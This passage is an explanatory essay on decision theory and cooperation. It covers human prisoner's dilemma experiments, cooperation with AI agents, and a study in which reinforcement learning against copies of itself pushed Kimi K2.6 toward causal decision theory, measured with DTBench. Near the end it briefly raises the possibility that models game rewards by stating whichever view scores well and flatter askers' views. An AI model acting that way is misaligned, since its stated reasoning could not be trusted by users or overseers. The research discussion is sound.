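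*Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) hypothesizes that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation as they do. Someone who cooperates for this reason could be like Hofstadter's superrational players, or like Grace, who overestimated how similar a stranger was to her.

Beliefs of this kind can lead a player to cooperate, as altruism can, but a player can have one without the other. Daley and Sadowski (2016), in their *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”*, show that in prisoner's dilemmas their model of magical thinking is logically distinct from models of altruism, dislike of inequality, and reciprocity. An experimenter could separate magical thinking from altruism by telling players the opponent's move. With the usual payoffs, someone who cares enough about the other player to cooperate will do so whatever the other does, so learning the move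 shouldn't change her choice. A player who cooperates only because she expects her opponent to match her move will defect once she learns what the opponent did.

Busemeyer and colleagues compare eight models that borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that anything in the brain is physically quantum. By ordinary probability, the rate of cooperation among people who don't know the opponent's move should be a weighted average of the rates among people who do, which puts it between 3 and 16 percent. The quantum models add a quantity called interference, which can push the rate outside that range. The simplest model, from a 2020 paper by Tesar, represents a player's beliefs as a pair of numbers, one for each move the opponent might make. A rotation turns this pair into another pair that represents her inclinations to cooperate and defect, and squaring those numbers gives the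 probabilities. One of the original numbers is zero when she knows the opponent's move. If she doesn't know it, both contribute before the squaring, so her probability of cooperating can be higher than any average of the probabilities for the two known moves.

That model can't fit the 1992 results exactly. With a rotation in two dimensions, the rates of cooperation against a known cooperator and a known defector must add up to 100 percent, but Shafir and Tversky's add up to 19 percent. A larger model might fit better, but even a perfect fit wouldn't show whether a player believed that her opponent's move depended on hers.

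### When asking about beliefs changes the choice

Experimenters can ask players what they expect, but asking affects what the players do. Busemeyer and colleagues describe two experiments that Croson published in 1999, in which some players had to predict their opponent's move before choosing. Requiring a prediction lowered cooperation from 77.5 to 55 percent in one experiment and from 62.5 to 42.5 percent in the other. Tesar found that 65 percent of players cooperated when they chose before predicting, and 42 percent when they predicted first.

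Making a prediction doesn't always reduce cooperation. Blanco and colleagues studied a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. When they asked players to predict how many people would cooperate in response, the share of first movers who cooperated rose from 28 to 55 percent. They attribute this to predictions leading people towards the best response to what they expect. Defecting was always the best response in Croson's game, but in Blanco's game enough second movers returned cooperation that first movers did better by cooperating.

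If this is right, asking players about their beliefs first prompts them to treat the opponent's move as fixed and look for the best response to it, as a follower of CDT would. Some players who would otherwise cooperate may therefore defect.

Asking for predictions after the choice has a different drawback. In Tesar's experiment, 52 percent of players who had already chosen predicted cooperation, compared with 39 percent of those who predicted first. People who had just cooperated may have wanted to justify it. They may also have taken their own choice as evidence of what others would do, as Hofstadter thought they should. Their predictions alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

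### People who expect a machine to cooperate

Preferences seem to explain much of how people treat cooperative machines. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) examined why people cooperate less with machines than with one another. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might expect machines to cooperate but be more willing to exploit them. The researchers had people in the United States play a single game against either another person or an AI agent, and asked what they expected the other player to do. They told participants that the agent's developers wanted it to weigh outcomes much as people do. The agent actually cooperated at random, at the rate the researchers had observed among people playing each other.

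In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 100, 70, 30 and 0 points, each worth two cents. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later repeated the experiment in Japan:

| Player and opponent | Expected cooperation | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, human | 59% | 49% | 71% |
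| United States, AI | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| Japan, human | 48% | 41% | 73% |
| Japan, AI | 45% | 42% | 70% |

The Americans' expectations of people and machines didn't differ significantly, nor did their confidence in them. But of those who expected cooperation, 46 percent defected against a machine and 29 percent against a person. These defectors resemble Iris, except that they often got what they wanted. The machine's move was independent of theirs, so a player who believed this and defected for that reason was right under all four theories. A player who cooperated because she expected the machine to match her had a false belief.

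These figures don't rule out a difference in how much players thought the other player's move depended on their own. Players gave one prediction and rated their confidence in it, but nobody asked what the other player would have done if they had chosen differently. With these payoffs, cooperating is better under EDT if a exceeds b by more than 3/7. Two groups could be equally likely to predict cooperation even if one of them thought that people matched their choices more often than machines did.

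A second game, the Trust game, avoids this problem. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player, or cooperate and let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. In the United States, 75 percent of second players cooperated with a person who had cooperated, and 34 percent did so with a machine. They already knew their partner's move and didn't have to guess it, so the gap most likely comes from what they wanted or thought they owed.

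Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply like to beat machines. They used a stag hunt, in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets more points than her opponent but fewer than she would have got by cooperating. Americans mostly took advantage of machines when they gained points by doing so. In the stag hunt, they cooperated with 86 percent of people and 80 percent of machines, which wasn't a significant difference.

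In Japan, 66 percent of second players in the Trust game returned cooperation to a person and 56 percent to a machine, and that difference wasn't significant either. Japanese players who exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans who had done the same rated theirs at 0.7. If a second player's guilt about exploiting a partner outweighs the value of 30 points to her, she does better by returning cooperation. This explanation is plausible but needs its own test, because the researchers asked about guilt only after the game and had made no prediction about it in advance. The contrast between the countries is clearer in the Trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the statistical comparison was inconclusive.

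Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told players exactly how their computer opponent would behave. It cooperated until the player defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. The game was repeated, with a known chance of continuing after each round, so a player's move affected what the computer did next. If that chance was 70 percent, always cooperating earned an average of 250 points and always defecting earned 190. If it was 10 percent, always defecting was better. In one group of students, 76 percent cooperated in the first round at the higher chance and only 10 percent at the lower, so they understood the game to some extent. But across three groups of participants, only 1 to 3 percent played every round as the theory predicts. Between 40 and 54 percent cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which could only lose them points.

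All four decision theories give the same advice in that game, and the players had no reason to misjudge their opponent. Their mistakes came from failing to work out a plan or stick to it. Some people who defect in a one-shot game may also lack a settled rule that could be at fault.

### Training a language model against copies of itself

Researchers can train a language model to defect and then see whether its views on decision theory change too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. All 32 training scenarios put the model in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In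 one scenario, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

In half the scenarios, the payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each. In the other half, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2.

At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to the same prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. On the usual scale, a cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 22/15, or about 1.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 39/15, or 2.6. The group's average is 1.75, so training makes defection more likely.

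The same thing happens in any mixed group. With k cooperators among n answers, a defector's total exceeds a cooperator's by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)

Each of the three differences is positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors always score higher than cooperators. With the usual payoffs and 16 answers, they lead by 17 points, or about 1.13 per opponent. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 2 per opponent, and if all 16 defect, each scores 1. In both cases every score equals the group's average, so the training reinforces nothing. The advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection therefore never affects what the model learns.

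Copies of one model can learn to defect against each other, even though their choices are correlated, because a language model's answers are partly random and each copy draws its answer separately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains the result with a model that cooperates 90 percent of the time. While the model's weights stay the same, the other copy cooperates with probability 0.9 whichever move this copy draws. Cooperating then has an average payoff of 1.8 and defecting 2.8, the same figures as for Rose after she remembered her trusting childhood.

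The correlation appears only across different sets of weights. Copies that cooperate 90 percent of the time average 1.9 against each other, while copies that cooperate 10 percent of the time average 1.1. A method that compared whole sets of weights could reward the more cooperative one, but this training compared only answers from the same weights. A reader of the Redwood Research blog pointed out that the result would change if the copies also shared their randomness and so always made the same move. Every cooperating answer would then score 2 and every defecting answer 1, so the training would favour cooperation.

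Separate randomness also affects what the model should do under EDT. Like Rose facing a stranger, the model should defect if it knows how often it cooperates, or if it considers every rate of cooperation equally likely. It should cooperate if it thinks it probably makes the same choice almost every time but doesn't know which. So a model that defects against its copy could be following EDT, depending on what it believes about how often it cooperates.

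One of the published transcripts suggests that Kimi's reasoning changed, rather than what it expected of its copy. Early in training, in the two-vendor scenario, it concluded that the other instance would do whatever it did, and held its price. At the end of training, it still noted that "symmetrical reasoning applies" and, like Maud, foresaw the bad outcome, in which both vendors slashed their prices. It slashed its own because that was better whatever the other did. But this is a single example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

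### From defecting to endorsing CDT

To test whether learning to defect in these games also changed a model's philosophical opinions, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it considered correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before. When it favoured another theory, it usually named FDT or UDT, and seldom EDT.

They also used a 2024 benchmark by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, now called DTBench. One part tests ability with questions that have correct answers, and another has 130 questions about attitudes, with each answer scored as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Separating the two helps distinguish a model that can't follow an argument from one that rejects its conclusion. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 had moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas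 against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, and the rest included stag hunts, games with several parties and abstract questions. Kimi still answered nearly 90 percent of the ability questions correctly, so it hadn't become much worse at understanding the theories.

The researchers are cautious about what this means for models in ordinary use, because they chose a very simple setting designed to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. Training with many agents on more realistic tasks might push models towards CDT much more weakly, and developers might easily override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of its size.

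So far, more capable models have favoured CDT less. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory 100 times out of 100. One reader thought this seemed to conflict with the Kimi result, since developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. One of DTBench's developers replied that companies probably weren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training, in which a model's reward depends on what its copies do. DTBench also has no separate category for FDT or UDT, so a model's preference for either can show up only in its answers to questions about EDT and CDT. The developer said the team would like to add questions about updatelessness.

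A stated preference for FDT may not reveal how a model chooses, either. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* considers several reasons why language models favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, including that it is the right answer and that it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, which human raters reward during training. Redwood Research similarly suggests that a model that cares only about its reward might defect whenever defecting scored well, but still endorse EDT in a philosophical discussion if it expected that to score well. A commenter on the Kimi study suspected that models guess what the person asking wants to hear, since people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it.

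Kimi's answers varied with the wording. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, the forum where many users favour FDT and similar theories, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the trained model answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum that cooperating was rational.
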